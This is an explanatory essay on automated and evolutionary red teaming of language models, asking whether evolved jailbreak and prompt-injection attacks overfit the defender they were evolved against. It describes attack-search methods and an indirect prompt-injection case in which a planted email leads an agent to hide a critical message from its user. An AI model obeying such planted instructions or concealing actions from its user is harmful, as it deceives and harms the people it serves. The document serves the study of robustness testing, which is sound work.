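# Do evolved adversarial attacks overfit the defender they co-evolve with?

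## How attacks are evolved against a model

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Early work on language models relied on people who wrote test questions by hand, which is expensive and limits how many failures anyone finds. In automated red teaming, a program proposes attacks, tries them on the model and builds on the ones that work. The model under attack is the defender (some papers call it the target or the victim). The attacker is the search procedure or trained model that produces the attacks, and a judge, often another model, decides whether an attack succeeded. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, on which the judge finds that the defender failed.

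An attacker that improves by trial and error against one defender may find weaknesses that many models share, or only weaknesses peculiar to that defender. The outcome depends a good deal on how the search works and which defenders it runs against.

### Three kinds of attack

A classifier sorts inputs into categories, for example by labelling a photo as a ship or a file as malware. A small change to an input can make the classifier label it wrongly, and researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI*, a survey by Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), defines the attacker's problem as a search for the permitted change that makes the classifier's error as large as possible. The One Pixel Attack, an early evolutionary method, can change only one pixel of an image, so it searches for which pixel to recolour and what colour to give it. Other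 attackers swap words in a sentence for near-synonyms, or alter a malicious program so that it evades a detector and still runs. Success is easy to check in all these cases because the classifier's label is either right or wrong.

Jailbreaks are harder to check. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to give an answer it was trained to refuse, for instance by rewording the request or presenting it as fictional role-play. Somebody has to read the reply and decide whether it is harmful. A search produces far too many replies for people to read, so the judge is usually a model too. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), for example, suggests using ordinary content-moderation models. These models make mistakes, and Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) warned in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* that a flawed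 judge can flag harmless replies and, worse, miss whole types of failure.

The newest attacks target agents, which are language models that can take actions such as reading email, browsing the web and editing files. In a direct prompt injection, the user's own message tries to override the developer's instructions. An indirect prompt injection comes from an attacker who plants instructions in something the agent will open. In one example from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email in the inbox contains an instruction to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In their public competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini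 2.5 Pro. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. A program can check the action by looking at which tools the agent used; a model judged the reply.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST. According to the OECD's summary, evasion (fooling a model with altered input) falls under predictive AI, and both forms of prompt injection fall under generative AI. The distinction matters for weighing evidence because a finding about jailbreaks is only as reliable as the judge that decides whether each attack succeeded, while a finding about altered photographs rests on undisputed labels.

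### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search starts with a population of candidate attacks and gives each a fitness score. It picks parents, favouring high scorers, and makes offspring by changing a parent slightly (mutation) or combining parts of two (crossover). It then scores the offspring, keeps the best candidates from the old population and the offspring combined, and repeats until the budget runs out. Dong and colleagues describe this general form, and most evolved attacks follow it with small changes.

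Depending on the attack, a candidate may be a list of pixels and colours, a prompt, or a document that an agent will read. An attack can mutate an image by slightly changing some numbers, and often mutates a prompt by using another language model to rewrite it. It then tries the candidate on the defender and scores what the defender does to measure the candidate's fitness. In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution* (2026), each candidate pairs a fixed image with evolving text. The judge receives only the defender's reply and a label for the intended harm, so its interpretation of the image and question cannot affect the score.

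Evolutionary attacks are appealing partly because the attacker needs no access to the defender's internals. Many other attack methods use gradients, which describe how each small change to the input would change the output, and computing them requires the model's weights. An evolutionary attack needs only what the defender returns, which can be a set of probabilities, a single label or a page of text. However, it requires a large number of queries, each of which may also need a call to the judge.

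The loop uses the defender only to test attacks, but every surviving attack has passed that test. An attack that exploits a weakness common to all chatbots gets the same score as one that exploits a quirk of this particular chatbot, so the score does not indicate whether an attack would work on another model.

*Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a search can keep selecting one effective family of attacks if it scores them only on harmfulness. Once a family scores slightly higher than the rest, its members produce more offspring, which can soon fill the population.

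### MAP-Elites on a small grid

Quality-diversity search addresses that problem by evolving many kinds of solution and keeping the best of each kind. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the usual algorithm, MAP-Elites, with robots as the running example. Instead of looking only for the fastest robot overall, the user looks for the fastest tall and heavy robot, the fastest tall and light one, and so on. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to jailbreaks, using a grid of ten attack styles by ten categories of harm. A grid of nine cells is enough to show how it works.

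To fill the grid at the start, the algorithm generates some random attacks, tries each on the defender, and puts each in the cell that matches its style and harm category. Where two attacks land in the same cell, the higher scorer stays. Suppose that this leaves six cells occupied, with invented scores from 0 (a flat refusal) to 1 (a fully harmful answer):

| | Fraud | Criminal planning | Violence |
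|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 0.2 | 0.7 | empty |
| Misspellings | 0.4 | empty | 0.1 |
| Appeal to authority | empty | 0.3 | 0.5 |

From here on the algorithm repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick an occupied cell at random, copy the attack in it and mutate the copy.
2. Try the mutant on the defender, and record its score and the cell it belongs in.
3. If that cell is empty or its occupant has a lower score, the mutant takes the place and the old occupant disappears. Otherwise the mutant disappears.

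Suppose the first draw picks the role-play attack on criminal planning, which has a score of 0.7. Mutation turns it into a misspelt request about fraud, which scores 0.6 based on the defender's reply. The attack already in that cell has only 0.4, so the mutant replaces it. The next draw picks the appeal to authority about violence. Its mutant, an appeal to authority about fraud, gets almost nothing out of the defender and scores 0.05, but its cell was empty, so it stays and may become a parent later. The third draw picks the new misspelt attack, and its mutant lands in the cell for role play and criminal planning with a score of 0.65. The algorithm discards this mutant because the attack already in that cell has 0.7, even though 0.65 would be the second-best score on the grid.

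Attacks are compared only with others in the same cell, so a strong family cannot displace the others. An attack in one cell can also lead to a good attack in another. The misspelt fraud attack in the example descends from a role-play attack in a different category, and a search confined to its own cell might have taken much longer to find it. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a separate search for each cell did.

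*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) measures the finished grid in two ways. Coverage is the share of cells that contain an attack, and the QD score is the sum of the attacks' scores. In the example, coverage rises from six of the nine cells to seven, and the QD score rises from 2.2 to 2.45. Both numbers measure variety only along the axes chosen beforehand. Two attacks in different rows can exploit the same flaw in the defender, and every score comes from a single model.

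### A language model as the attacker

The other main approach trains a language model to write the attacks. In 2022, Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one model write questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier scored how offensive the answers were. Before reinforcement learning, the question-writer produced half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive answer. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely. In the most successful run, the rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the same word. A penalty for drifting from the original question-writer kept the questions more varied, but the researchers had to weaken it to reach that rate.

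Many recent attackers learn from groups of attempts. In *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026), the attacker writes twelve attempts at each of four attack goals per round. The 48 attempts go to the target system, a scorer rates the results, and the program removes duplicates, updates the attacker and loads the new version for the next round. The update compares attempts at the same goal with one another. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the formula for this comparison: the attempt's reward minus its group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

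Suppose three of twelve attempts succeed, with a reward of 1, and nine fail, with a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets a value of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, and the update makes text like the successes more likely and text like the failures less likely. If all twelve attempts fail or all twelve succeed, every value is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that goal. The attacker can therefore improve only if the defender blocks some, but not all, of its attempts at a given goal.

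Evolution produces a collection of attack texts, whereas reinforcement learning produces a model that can write new attacks, including for defenders it never trained against. Overfitting could therefore mean something different for such a model, but both methods have a similar tendency to settle on a narrow range of attacks. *Active Attacks* (2025) argues that an attacker trained only to maximize reward against an unchanging defender ends up exploiting a few kinds of high-reward prompt.

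### One defender, a changing defender, or many

The simplest arrangement keeps the defender fixed and changes only the attacker. Perez and colleagues did this, as did Bullwinkel and colleagues in the first stage of their training, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the defender. A fixed defender makes scores from different rounds easy to compare, but it also lets the attacker keep adapting to one model's quirks indefinitely.

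Alternating updates change both the attacker and the defender. Bullwinkel and colleagues train the attacker for a set number of steps while the defender stays fixed, then swap. One judge score rewards the two sides in opposite directions, so an attack that earns the attacker 0.8 earns the defender 0.2. A defender could win this game by refusing everything, so the researchers mix in harmless requests and reward helpful answers to them. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) addresses the same problem within the game by letting the attacker also win if it gets the defender to refuse a harmless request. Training both sides with reinforcement learning in this way is usually called self-play.

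Co-evolution is the broader term for any set-up in which attacker and defender are each selected or trained against the other, and it predates today's language models. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly, Toutouh and colleagues, 2020) describes two populations of small programs, one of network attacks and one of defences. The algorithm breeds new attacks, tests them against the current defences, and replaces the worst old attack with the best new one if the new one does better. It then does the same for the defences. Each score applies only to that round's opponents, and the basic version does not check whether a new attack would still beat the defences of ten rounds ago.

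The remaining arrangement sets the attacker against a population of defenders, which may be different models or stored earlier versions of one model. In *GPT-Red*, OpenAI's Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained their attacker against a varied group of defenders that were also learning. Using a population takes more computation. O'Reilly and colleagues compare pairing each attack with a single defence and pairing every attack with every defence. With populations of 100, the first takes 100 contests per generation and the second takes 10,000.

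When an attack is tested against several defenders, the results also have to be combined into one score. O'Reilly and colleagues list the average, maximum, minimum and median as options, and the choice can decide what kind of attack survives. For example, a specialist attack might always beat one defender out of ten and never beat the other nine, while a generalist beats each of the ten half the time. The average favours the generalist, 0.5 to 0.1, but the maximum favours the specialist, 1.0 to 0.5. A population of defenders therefore favours general attacks only if the scoring rewards them.

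### What the attacks are for

Developers use evolved attacks to test and train new models. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) reports that Rainbow Teaming was used for both purposes on Meta's Llama 3 models. OpenAI used GPT-Red to test and train GPT-5.6.

Overfitting makes a low success rate hard to interpret. The new model may be robust, or the attacks may have depended on quirks of an older model that the new one doesn't share. Dziemian and colleagues, for example, published 95 attacks written by people that had worked on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, but on none of the closed models in their competition. A test made up of those 95 would have given every closed model there a perfect score, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though 8.5% of people's attempts against it succeeded.

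If attacks fit only the defender they evolved against, a developer who trains the next model on them may be fixing weaknesses that model doesn't have. This could waste effort and perhaps give the developer false confidence. Wallace and colleagues argue that models trained on limited sets of attacks soon overfit to the patterns in them and remain vulnerable to an adversary who adapts.

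## What it means for an attack to overfit a defender

A machine-learning model overfits when it learns accidental features of its training examples, so that it does well on those examples and worse on new ones. For an evolved attack, the defender corresponds to the training examples. The attack may rely on a quirk of that defender, such as a phrase that happens to get this one chatbot to comply. An attack overfits its defender if it succeeds against that defender but less well against comparable held-out defenders, after adjusting for how hard each is to attack. A held-out defender is one used only to test the attacks, not to produce them.

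Both qualifications in that definition matter. Nearly every attack would look general if the held-out defenders were chatbots with no safety training, because they answer harmful requests even when asked directly. If the held-out defenders were much better protected than the original, nearly every attack would look specific to the original.

### Other reasons for a drop in success

If attacks evolved against one chatbot work much less often on another, the reason may be that the second is harder to attack. Attacks evolved against it from scratch would then do poorly too, and the drop would be little evidence that the original attacks had overfit the first chatbot.

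The developer may also have patched the weakness that the attacks exploited, which is likely when developers train new models on attacks found against old ones. If most chatbots had that weakness, the attacks were general and the new model has become immune to them. Success rates on the old and new models alone cannot distinguish this case from one where the attacks exploited a quirk that the new model never had. Attacks on a general weakness should still work on most other models, so testing them on held-out models can distinguish the two cases, provided that nobody has trained those models on the same attacks or otherwise patched them.

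Collapse, or loss of variety, describes a collection of attacks, while overfitting describes how their success depends on the defender. For example, the repetitive questions that Perez and colleagues' attacker wrote might or might not have drawn offensive answers from other chatbots. A hundred near-copies of one prompt might work on every chatbot in use, and a hundred very different prompts might each exploit a different quirk of the same chatbot. Collapse still makes overfitting harder to measure. Near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, so testing a hundred of them on a new defender yields little more information than testing one.

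The remaining possibility is that the attack fooled the judge and not the defender. The search rewards any reply the judge flags as harmful, including harmless ones flagged by mistake, and these mistakes accumulate with more attempts. If a defender never gives a harmful reply but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its replies, an attacker who sends 100 variants of a prompt has an 87% chance of at least one false success, assuming the judge's mistakes are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) criticises standard evaluations for counting an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its samples. The paper corrects the reported rates by the judge's precision, the probability that a flagged reply is harmful. With a precision of 70%, for example, a reported ASR of 60% becomes an expected 42%. The correction significantly lowered the success rates of several attack methods. The paper recommends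 collecting several flagged replies for each harmful behaviour instead of stopping at the first.

Judge errors can distort a transfer test in either direction. An attack might make one chatbot reply in a muddled style that the judge mistakes for harmful content. If another chatbot doesn't adopt the style, the measured success rate falls and the attack appears to have overfitted, although it never worked. If every chatbot adopts the style and the same judge scores them all, the attack appears to be general. False flags also matter more on a well-protected defender, where real successes are rare. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies can account for most of a success rate of 8%, but only a small part of one of 60%. A second judge that had no role in the search can help catch these errors, as long as it doesn't make the same mistakes.

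### Stored attacks, attackers and algorithms

After a search, someone could try three things on a new defender. The first is the stored attack, which is a fixed text or image. The second is the attacker, if the search trained one. This is a language model that writes new attacks and may adjust them to the replies it gets. The third is the search algorithm, which can start again on the new defender with nothing carried over from the old one. Each can generalise when the others don't.

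A replay sends stored attacks unchanged to another defender, while a rerun lets the attacker produce new attacks against it. Their success rates can differ widely. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) found that 12.3% of attacks freshly evolved against Google's Gemma 4 drew a harmful answer, compared with 1.4–2.8% of attacks replayed from earlier Gemma models. A gap like that means the algorithm can succeed against both defenders, even though few of the attacks it produces work on both.

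The opposite can happen too. Reinforcement learning might train an attacker to write only one kind of prompt, which might work on almost every chatbot. The stored attacks would then do very well in a replay. But the attacker would have no other kind of prompt to try against the first chatbot that blocks this one. If every attempt against that chatbot fails, the usual training update also gives the attacker nothing to learn from.

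For a trained attacker, it also matters whether learning continues during the rerun. An attacker with frozen weights relies on what it learned from the old defender. If it fails while frozen but succeeds after further training, its earlier training may have helped it learn faster or may have contributed nothing. To find out, a researcher would have to give an untrained attacker the same number of attempts against the new defender and see whether it succeeds as quickly.

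The right test depends on the purpose. A developer who runs a library of old attacks on every new model relies on attacks transferring between models. Reruns matter more for predicting how well a new model will withstand hostile users, because those users can run their own searches against it. A low success rate in a replay is weak evidence that the model is safe against them.

### Splitting a drop into its parts

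Researchers can use a transfer matrix to separate a defender's hardness from an attack's specificity. The matrix is a table of success rates whose rows show which defender the attacks were made for and whose columns show which defender they are tested on. The numbers below are invented. The last row instead gives the success rates of ordinary harmful requests that no search has improved.

| | Tested on D1 | Tested on D2 |
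|---|---|---|
| Attacks made for D1 | 60% | 15% |
| Attacks made for D2 | 40% | 25% |
| Unevolved prompts | 20% | 10% |

Attacks evolved against D1 succeed 60% of the time on D1 but 15% of the time on D2, a loss of 45 percentage points. Overfitting explains only part of this loss. Even attacks evolved against D2 succeed there only 25% of the time, so 35 points of the loss (from 60% to 25%) are due to D2's hardness. The other 10 points (from 25% to 15%) are specificity, which is what the attacks lose by having evolved against the wrong defender.

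We can use the bottom row to calculate how much of the benefit of evolution carried over between defenders. Evolving attacks against D2 raises their success on D2 from 10% to 25%, a gain of 15 points. Attacks evolved against D1 reach 15% on D2, a gain of 5 points, so a third of the possible gain carried over. Attacks evolved against D2 gain 20 of a possible 40 points on D1, or half. A paper that left out the unevolved prompts could accurately report that D1's attacks were 60% as successful on D2 as attacks made for it (15% against 25%), but most of that success (10 of the 15 points) would have come without evolution.

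Biologists face the same problem when they ask whether a population has adapted to its own habitat. They often move individuals between habitats and compare how well they survive or reproduce. Kawecki and Ebert (2004), in *Conceptual issues in local adaptation*, distinguish two ways of reading the results. A "home vs away" comparison follows one population across habitats, which mixes up adaptation with the quality of the habitat. For example, a plant adapted to poor soil may still grow better in rich soil. A "local vs foreign" comparison looks at different populations within one habitat, and Kawecki and Ebert argue that this is the comparison that reveals local adaptation.

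For attacks, this means comparing success rates down a column of the matrix, not along a row. The attacks made for D2 succeed 10 percentage points more often than those made for D1 when the target is D2, but 20 points less often when it is D1. A comparison along the row would suggest no special fit to D2, because the attacks made for D2 succeed more often against D1 (40%) than against D2 (25%).

To show overfitting, the attacks made for each defender need to score higher on that defender than the attacks made for the other. If the attacks made for D2 had scored 70% on D1, better than D1's own, the natural explanation for their lead on D2 would be that they were better attacks in general, perhaps because their search ran longer.

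Search effort also affects the split. Suppose a longer search against D2 raised the local success rate from 25% to 35%. D2's hardness would shrink to 25 points, specificity would double to 20, and the share of the gain that carried over would fall from a third to a fifth, even though the attacks from D1 and both defenders stayed the same. These figures are meaningful only if the searches had similar budgets. It also helps to retest the finished attacks on their own defender before filling in the table, because chatbots often answer the same prompt differently, and a search that keeps the highest scorers will keep some attacks that had one lucky reply.

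Even with equal budgets, two sets of attacks will differ by chance, and one may happen to suit one defender better. Kawecki and Ebert argue that two populations are too few to distinguish local adaptation from such chance differences. Where each habitat is unique, they suggest testing every population at home and in at least two other habitats, and using the variation among the foreign pairings as the baseline. For attacks, this would mean running several independent searches against each of several defenders. Researchers who train game-playing agents use a similar table, called joint-policy correlation, to compare partners or opponents that trained together with ones that didn't.

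### Attackers against earlier and later defenders

In co-evolution, the defenders in the table can be successive versions of one model. Comparisons across time are especially useful because the scores from the run itself are hard to interpret. Simione and Nolfi (2019) point out in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* that an attacker whose success rate stays level may have stopped improving or may be improving as fast as the defender. A rising rate may only mean that the defender has got worse.

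Simione and Nolfi distinguish progress against current opponents (local), earlier opponents (historical) and all possible opponents (global). They call a change opportunistic if it improves results against current opponents but worsens them against others. This is very close to overfitting a defender, and they compare their remedy to the use of validation data in machine learning to prevent overfitting.

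Cliff and Miller introduced the best-known test, "current individual versus ancestral opponent" (CIAO), in 1995 while evolving simulated pursuers and evaders. After the run, the best individual of each generation on one side plays the best opponent from its own generation and from every earlier one (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004, *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*). Each result becomes a shaded cell in a grid. If the population made steady progress, the shading changes smoothly across the grid, because the older the opponent, the bigger the win. If the two sides cycled through the same strategies, the grid has diagonal bands, because individuals easily beat their opponents' recent ancestors but lose to those from somewhat further back.

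Actual plots are rarely so clear. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, eight showed progress, four showed none, and ten had an irregular patchwork they call tartan. None had regular bands. Some researchers had taken tartan as a sign of cycling, so Cartlidge and Bullock evolved players of rock-paper-scissors, where cycling is easy to produce. They found that either irregular cycling or random drift could produce tartan. A CIAO plot can therefore show that a late attacker loses to an early defender, but finding out why may take further analysis.

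A CIAO plot also leaves out future opponents. An attacker may beat every past defender and still fail against a new one. Defenders from later generations can test for this, because the attacker cannot have trained against them. Simione and Nolfi used both past and future opponents to test simulated predator and prey robots that had evolved for 150,000 generations. Plain co-evolution, with every robot evaluated against all current opponents, produced neither historical nor global progress. A version that holds some opponents back produced both. It evolves ten robots against ten of the 80 opponents for 100 generations, then ranks the results against all 80, so robots that improved only against their ten training opponents tend to drop out.

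The successful runs show that scores against current opponents can be misleading. On a scale that rewards faster captures, the final predators scored only about 0.25 against prey of their own generation but about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. Both predators and prey had improved a great deal. However, opponents from the same run share a history, and both sides may have adapted to it. Simione and Nolfi mention a stricter test that uses opponents from a separate run of the same experiment.

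Biologists run a version of this test with bacteria and phages, the viruses that infect them. Many microbes survive freezing, so researchers can thaw old samples and expose phages to bacteria from their past, present and future. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains that these time-shift experiments are useful because the adaptations of contemporaries tend to cancel each other out, and holding one side fixed in time reveals the change. In experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, Buckling and Rainey found that phages came to infect a wider range of bacteria over time, while the bacteria came to resist a wider range of phages. But according to the review *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?*, Hall and colleagues later found that this broadening levelled off in the same system and gave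 way to fluctuation. They attributed the change to the growing trade-offs of being a generalist. Phages that could infect all the bacteria did appear in some populations, so a lack of suitable mutations can't have been the reason, but selection did not always favour them.

### Generalisation as an expected score

Nobody can test an attack against all possible defenders, so global progress has to be estimated from a sample. Chong, Tiño and Yao worked out how to do this for games in *Measuring Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (2008). They define the generalisation performance of a strategy as its expected score against opponents drawn from some distribution:

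G(i) = Σ P(j) · g(i, j)

Here g(i, j) is the score of strategy i against opponent j, P(j) is the probability of drawing that opponent, and the sum runs over all opponents. Their test case was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. A simple version with three levels of cooperation has 59,049 possible strategies, few enough to play against every one. With four levels there are more than 17 billion, so Chong and colleagues estimate G(i) as the average score against N opponents drawn at random.

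They also bound the estimate's error. If R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible score, and N is the number of random opponents, the probability of an error of ε or more is at most R² / (4Nε²). With scores between 0 and 1, 250 random opponents are enough for a 90% chance of landing within 0.1 of the true value, however many opponents exist in total. With five, the probability of an error of 0.3 or more could be as high as 56%. Estimates are usually better than this worst case, but transfer results that rest on a handful of models still call for caution. The formula also assumes that opponents are drawn independently at random, which chatbots are not. A few companies make most of them, often with similar data and methods, so success on five chatbots may be weaker evidence than success on five independently drawn opponents.

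The result depends heavily on which opponents are in the sample. Many possible strategies in a game are poor, and beating them proves little. Chong and colleagues therefore built a second test set of strong opponents by generating large batches of strategies and keeping the best from each. The evolved players did worse against these than against random ones. Similarly, averaging an attack's success rate over many poorly protected chatbots would make the attack look more general than it is against the models people most want to test.

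To tell whether an attack overfits, we have to compare its success on the training defender with its success on other defenders, allowing for how hard each is to attack. A low expected score isn't enough. An attack that succeeds 5% of the time on every chatbot has a low expected score, and in that sense generalises badly, but it is no more specific to one chatbot than to another.

### Why evolved attacks might end up narrow and local

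There is a simple argument for expecting evolved attacks to overfit, and it has four premises:

1. Selection depends only on how the current defender responds.
2. What beats that defender depends mostly on its own peculiarities, and much less on weaknesses that it has in common with other models.
3. When the defender changes, the search loses attacks that have stopped working, including ones that would still work on other models.
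4. Reward concentrates the search on a few strategies.

If all four hold, evolved attacks should become narrow, with only a few kinds surviving, and local, with little success against other defenders.

The premise about selection is true by design of any search that tests its attacks on one defender at a time, but it doesn't by itself show that the attacks will overfit. A search against a single chatbot would still produce general attacks if all chatbots shared that chatbot's easiest weaknesses. The argument therefore depends mainly on the claim about peculiarities, which concerns defenders rather than evolution. That claim could hold for some kinds of model and fail for others, and only tests on held-out defenders can settle it.

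The loss of old attacks matters when the defender is learning too. Over a long run the attacker meets many versions of the defender, and if it kept every attack that worked, it might build a broad collection even while adapting to one version at a time. Chong and colleagues list forgetting, where a solution dies out and the search has to find it again later, among the known failures of co-evolution. Developers can try to prevent this by storing old attacks, or old defenders to test against, but Simione and Nolfi note that players can overfit to the archive of stored opponents.

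The attacks are narrow because the search concentrates on a few strategies, and adding variety need not make them work on other chatbots. MAP-Elites preserves many kinds of attack, but if it tests them all on one chatbot, it may fill its grid with attacks that work only there. Evolving against a population of chatbots has the opposite limitation, because one prompt that beats them all could still displace the other attacks.

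## Cycling, forgetting and overspecialisation in games

Researchers evolved players against each other in games and simulations long before chatbots existed. Games suit this work because the rules determine who won, so a judge's mistakes can't affect the result, and because a program can play thousands of matches against opponents it never trained with. The results are relevant to two premises of the argument for overfitting: that selection depends only on the current opponent, and that a search loses old solutions once they stop working.

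### Four failure modes

O'Reilly and colleagues list four ways in which co-evolution can fail to produce better players. In cycling, players keep switching to whatever beats their current opponents and eventually return to strategies they had abandoned. Forgetting means that a player can no longer beat an opponent that its ancestors could beat. Overspecialisation means that a player learns to beat some of its opponents and neglects the rest. Disengagement happens when one side is so far ahead that every contest ends the same way. Selection then can't favour the better players, because their scores are the same as everyone else's on their side.

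Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, illustrates overspecialisation with tennis. If one population of players reacts slowly, the other can win by hitting the ball harder, and power may keep rising for generations while accuracy and stamina decline. A good all-rounder would beat the resulting players. Cartlidge relates this to overfitting in machine learning. Forgetting can happen in a similar way. When no current opponent tests an ability, random mutations can erode it without lowering the player's score.

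According to *Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021), overspecialisation is more likely when a problem has several objectives, and disengagement is more likely when one side has an easier task than the other. Cycling is more likely in intransitive games, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A.

### Winning every round and getting nowhere

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest intransitive game. Suppose each player always makes the same move, and a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Each round of training finds the best response to the current player, and that response becomes the next player to beat.

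| Current player | Best response | Score against current player | Average score against all three moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Paper | 1 | 0 |
| Paper | Scissors | 1 | 0 |
| Scissors | Rock | 1 | 0 |

In rock-paper-scissors, a search that starts at rock and always switches to the move that beats its current one is back at rock after three wins. Its average score never improves, because each move beats one move, draws with itself and loses to the third, which averages (1 + 0 − 1) / 3 = 0. Each new move also overfits the move it was chosen to beat. It scores 1 against that move and averages −0.5 against the other two, although all three are equally hard to beat.

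Two separate populations can also cycle. Simione and Nolfi describe how this could happen with predators and prey. The predators use a strategy A that defeats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, a close relative of B that defeats A, and the predators respond with D, a close relative of A that defeats C. But B defeats D, so the prey return to B and the predators return to A. Each step requires only small mutations and improves performance against the current opponents.

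In a transitive game, by contrast, a player who beats the current champion also beats everyone the champion could beat, so selection against only the latest opponent is enough for lasting progress and the search needs no memory of earlier ones. Çakman (2008) co-evolved neural networks to play backgammon and found the game highly transitive. That may help explain why TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s, became one of the world's best players through self-play at a time when the same approach did less well in other games. Cartlidge mentions two further explanations, the dice and how easily a player's fortunes can reverse. Dice force players into positions they wouldn't have chosen, which may give them some of the variety that would have to come from a range of opponents in other games.

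Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, built games out of numbers to study these differences. In their intransitive game, each player is a pair of numbers, and two players compare only the number on which they are closer together. Take A = (2, 7), B = (6, 6) and C = (3, 5). A and B are closer on the second number, so A wins by 7 to 6. B and C are also closer on the second number, where B wins by 6 to 5. But C and A are closer on the first number, where C wins by 3 to 2. A search that starts from A can therefore move to C, then to B, then back to A, with each player beating the one before it. The step from A to C lowers the sum of the player's two numbers from 9 to 8. Watson and Pollack distinguish between the performance a player perceives and its performance on an external measure. In this game, perceived performance keeps improving while performance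 on the external measure doesn't.

They also found that several dimensions can cause failure even without intransitivity. In a game where the number on which two players differ most decides the match, a player's current opponents may all differ from it mainly on the first number. Its second number then never affects a result and can decay.

Disengagement can stop progress even in a fully transitive game. Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge used a game in which each player is a string of 100 bits, all zero at the start, and the player with more ones wins. They evolved two populations of 25 for 1,000 generations. When mutation was equally likely to set a bit to one or to zero, both populations reached 100 ones, although mutation without selection would have left them near 50. The researchers then biased mutation towards ones in one population and towards zeros in the other. The populations improved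 together at first and then disengaged. After disengagement, only mutation acts on them, and it pulls the weaker population towards 25 ones.

### Sorting networks and their parasites

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) reports the best-known early success of co-evolution. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares two items and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Between 1962 and 1969, mathematicians cut the number of steps needed to sort 16 items from 65 to 60. Hillis evolved 65,536 networks at a time for up to 5,000 generations and scored each by how many of a random sample of test lists it sorted correctly. The best network needed 65 steps.

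Hillis saw two reasons for this. One or a few fairly good networks spread through the population early, and progress then stopped. The tests also became too easy, and almost every network passed most of them. He therefore evolved the tests as well. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 lists, scored by how many of them the network at the same place on a grid failed to sort. As soon as one imperfect network became common, parasites that exploited its flaws multiplied. With parasites, the best network needed 61 steps, one more than the record.

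The parasites are the attackers here, and they adapted closely to whichever networks were common at the time. That did no harm, because Hillis wanted good networks rather than good tests. He could also check a network completely, since one that sorts all 65,536 sequences of 16 zeros and ones will sort any 16 inputs. Attacks that fit only the current defender may therefore still help improve it, provided the improvement is measured independently. How much the parasites helped is less certain. Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, criticises Hillis's paper for its lack of proper measurements and comparisons. The paper's two headline figures each describe the best network found.

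### Keeping old opponents

Rosin and Belew introduced the hall of fame, the usual remedy for forgetting, in the 1990s. As Casas describes it, the algorithm saves the best parasite of every generation and tests new hosts against both the saved and current parasites. Rosin and Belew tried it on Nim and three-dimensional tic-tac-toe, along with two other techniques, competitive fitness sharing and shared sampling. Competitive fitness sharing splits the reward for beating a parasite among all the hosts that beat it. If nine hosts each beat the same nine parasites, and a tenth host beats only the tenth parasite, a count of wins would give the tenth host 1 point and the others 9 each. With sharing, every host gets exactly one point, so the tenth host's unusual ability has a good chance of surviving. Shared sampling picks a strong and varied set of parasites to test against when there is no time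 to play them all.

In rock-paper-scissors, a hall of fame would stop the cycling, because once it holds equal numbers of all three moves, no move has an average advantage against it. But it would not produce a player who beats everyone, because no such player exists. The best strategy is to choose among the three moves at random.

A hall of fame also has drawbacks. As it grows, each current opponent counts for less. If one opponent is saved per generation, a new one makes up 1% of the test after 99 generations. Nolfi and Floreano tried the method on predator and prey robots in 1998. The robots became better at beating archived opponents, but Simione and Nolfi report that they were less effective overall than robots evolved without an archive. They think that the growing number of old opponents makes the search settle early, so the archive fills with a few similar kinds of opponent and the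 robots overfit to them. Random opponents avoid that problem because they are always new, but they never get stronger, so players don't learn to beat good ones.

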